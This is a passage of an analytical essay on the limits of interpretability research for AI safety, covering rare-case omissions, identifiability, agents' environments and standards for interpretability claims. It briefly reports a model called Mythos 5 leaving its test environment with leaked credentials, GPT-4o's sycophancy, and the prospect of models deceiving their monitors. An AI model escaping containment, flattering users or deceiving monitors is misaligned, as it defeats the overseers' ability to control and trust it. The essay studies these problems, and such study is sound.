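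Hendrycks argues that much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule gets right. A short account of the model leaves out these cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The omission would barely lower ordinary measures of accuracy. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 answers, an account that never predicts the harm can still be right 99.99% of the time.

Hendrycks also cites a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, researchers found a group of components that seemed to carry out a particular task, but these performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates how much the sparse autoencoders available at the time left out. Inserting one into a single layer usually made a model predict text about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a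 hundredth, of the computing power. This estimate relies on extrapolating from how performance improves with computing power.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answered sceptics in general a few months after Hendrycks's article. Potts argues that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists are still trying to understand. That is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't solve the problem of length, because nobody can remember a terabyte of numbers, even with access to all of them.

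Potts concedes that interpretability had no clear success in safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody had foreseen the problem by analysing the model's circuits or activations.

A better reply to Hendrycks is that an account of a model can be short if it answers only one question. A persona vector, for example, is a single direction that leaves out nearly everything about the model, but researchers could use it to forecast how training would affect one trait.

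Hendrycks accepts part of this and recommends studying patterns across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather systems without tracing every molecule. Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift, and Lindsey writes that its new research includes describing models at different levels of abstraction. But a single direction in a model's activations leaves out even more than a long list of features does, so rare behaviour is a problem for Hendrycks's approach too.

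Another possibility is to simplify a model without leaving anything out. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose restructuring a network into simpler parts that together compute the same function. For example, if two neurons always have identical activations, engineers can merge them and add up their outgoing weights without changing any output. Such changes preserve the rare cases, but they shorten the account only to the extent that the network is redundant, so a large model with little redundancy will still need a long account.

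An incomplete account of a model also limits what researchers can conclude from finding nothing wrong. Neel Nanda, quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), is optimistic about using interpretability to "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". A partial account can be enough to show that a model has a dangerous tendency, but to rule one out, researchers would need to know that it isn't in the part they left out.

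### When more than one account fits

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the people's emotions. The analysis had tested a great many spots without correcting for chance matches.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a paper from December 2025, describes similar results from networks that have learned nothing. In a demonstration, the researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a language model with random weights. They found patterns in its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could tell positive from negative reviews better than chance. Other studies have used sparse autoencoders to extract readable features from random networks, and other methods to extract plausible causal explanations.

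Some of these findings are flukes. If researchers test 500 correlations and accept any that chance would produce one time in twenty, they should expect about 25 false ones. The probe's success on a random network is harder to dismiss. The network still turns "wonderful" and "dreadful" into different numbers, so its activations carry information about the review. This does not show that the network has learned to judge reviews.

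*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces many such failures to a lack of identifiability. The paper treats an explanation e as a simple model that answers questions about the network, such as what it would output if someone switched off a certain neuron. Its error is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error, ignoring harmless differences such as the order of the neurons. If several are tied, the evidence can't tell researchers which one to believe.

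The counting and nesting rules give the same answers on every string used to train the bracket-judging network, but they disagree on "))((", so adding that string to the questions distinguishes them. Removing a question never helps distinguish explanations, because those that already agree will still agree, and others may begin to agree as well.

Experiments on a network's internals can also support two different explanations equally well. Suppose a network detects fraud by two routes, one based on the amount of a payment and the other on the country it goes to, and either is enough to raise an alarm. One group of researchers tests the network on large payments to a suspicious country, keeping only the first route, and another group runs the same test keeping only the second. Both find that the alarm still works, so each has a simple explanation that passes its test. But the first group would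 wrongly predict no alarm for a small payment to that country.

Researchers who exhaustively studied toy networks found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help to choose between two that are equally simple.

The proposed remedy starts by applying the same method to the trained network and to copies with random weights. For example, a probe might be right 85% of the time on the trained network and between 66% and 72% of the time on 20 random copies. If training had made no difference, the trained network would have only a 1 in 21 chance, or about 4.8%, of scoring highest. The comparison also gives a more realistic measure of the effect. The probe's accuracy on the trained network is 35 points above guessing, but only 13 points above its accuracy on the best random copy.

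Researchers can answer narrower questions with other comparisons, such as resetting one part of the network, shuffling the labels or randomly rotating a layer's activations. The Network Dissection team made an early comparison of this kind using random mixtures of activations. The paper also recommends that researchers state how uncertain their explanation is and report all the explanations that remain tied instead of picking one.

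The paper exempts exploratory work from these tests, along with studies of what people understand, such as experiments in which students predict a model's answers. Interpretability researchers also have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can read and change any activation. If several explanations fit the evidence equally well but all predict the same thing, researchers can make a forecast without choosing between them. Where the predictions differ, researchers know which case to test next.

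### Causes outside the model

Potts's description of networks as closed systems fits a model that answers one question at a time, but it fits less well when the model works as an agent, using tools and keeping notes for hours or days. *barriers to mechanistic interpretability for agi safety*, a write-up of a talk at MIT, argues that advanced systems will learn as they go and do much of their thinking outside themselves, for example in files they write and later reread. Reasoning about such a system also requires a model of its environment.

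A misconfigured test environment and leaked credentials helped cause the PyPI incident, and nobody could have found either in the weights of Mythos 5, even with a perfect account of its mechanisms.

Such an account might, however, have included a conditional prediction. A chemist can say that sugar in a dry jar is soluble without knowing whether anyone will add water. Similarly, an inspector might say that the model will leave its test environment if it has internet access and can't finish the task within the rules. Anthropic later tested something close to this when it replayed the task.

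It is hard to know which conditions to include in a prediction, because twenty yes-or-no facts about a model's surroundings can combine in more than a million ways. Errors also build up over a long task. If an inspector's predictions are right 99% of the time at each step, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 200 steps right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. It is easier to predict something that should hold at every step, such as that the model never uses credentials it wasn't given, because the inspector doesn't have to predict which steps the model will take. But the prediction still has to hold in situations that other people and systems create.

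### Predicting a more capable system

A spectator who can't predict a strong chess engine's moves can still be sure that it will beat a grandmaster. Anyone who could predict all its moves unaided could play as well as the engine by making those moves. If an AI becomes better than people at finding ways to reach a goal, people may be able to foresee that it will succeed but not how.

Inspecting a chess engine can help even a player too weak to predict its moves. Suppose the engine evaluates positions mostly by counting pieces. A club player who knows this can expect it to overrate its extra rook when blocked pawns make the rook useless. The player would probably still lose, but would know one kind of position in which to doubt the engine's evaluation. Predicting where a system will fail may therefore require much less ability than predicting what it will do.

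In October 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, set a much higher standard, which requires people to predict what an AI would think as it departs from human thought. Current methods are poorly suited to this because persona vectors and natural language autoencoders both depend on human concepts, which may fit an AI's thoughts less well the more those thoughts differ from ours.

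One could object that this standard is too high. People can't predict one another's thoughts either, and Hendrycks observes that drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next. Less ambitious predictions, such as whether a model will try to deceive its monitor, can be useful. Nanda doesn't expect any current line of research to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but thinks that making earlier systems safer "would be enough to justify investment", as Henry reports.

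The objection is a convincing defence of interpretability research, but a less convincing defence of building a system that people couldn't stop if they had misjudged it. If people can't meet Yudkowsky's standard for such a system, that might be a reason not to build it.

### A standard for interpretability claims

Lee and colleagues propose, more modestly, that claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rated four families of methods against these criteria, and none met all three.

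| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

The ratings are judgements made without a scoring rule. Sparse autoencoders did badly on reproducibility partly because their features depend on the data used to train them. In one case, researchers identified a feature in chats for refusing requests, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues use "prediction" to mean anticipating failures that nobody has thought to test for, so concept bottleneck models get a "no" even though anyone can calculate their answers from the concept scores.

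In one thought experiment, nobody has yet noticed gender bias in translation models. Researchers find that a model's internal directions for profession and gender are entangled, so they write test sentences about female doctors to see whether the model translates them as male. For this to count as a real prediction, the researchers have to choose a measure of entanglement beforehand. They might predict that the model will get gender wrong more often for professions whose directions lie closer to "male". That prediction would be false if the errors were unrelated to the directions.

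This standard is most useful when several accounts fit the same evidence, as with the neuron that could be labelled "doctor" or "man", because researchers can choose between them by testing a prediction about a new case. It also helps with causes outside the model, as long as researchers state the conditions under which a claim should hold. A claim about one network can fail a test even if no method works for every program, so Rice's theorem does not rule this standard out.

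Hendrycks's argument is harder to answer this way. Testing can show that a short account is wrong about unusual cases, but only if someone thinks to try them, and a test of a few hundred answers may miss a behaviour that appears once in 10,000. The standard helps least with systems more capable than the people studying them. Researchers can check their predictions on the models they have, but they would have to assume that the same methods will work on a model whose reasoning is unlike anything they have tested.
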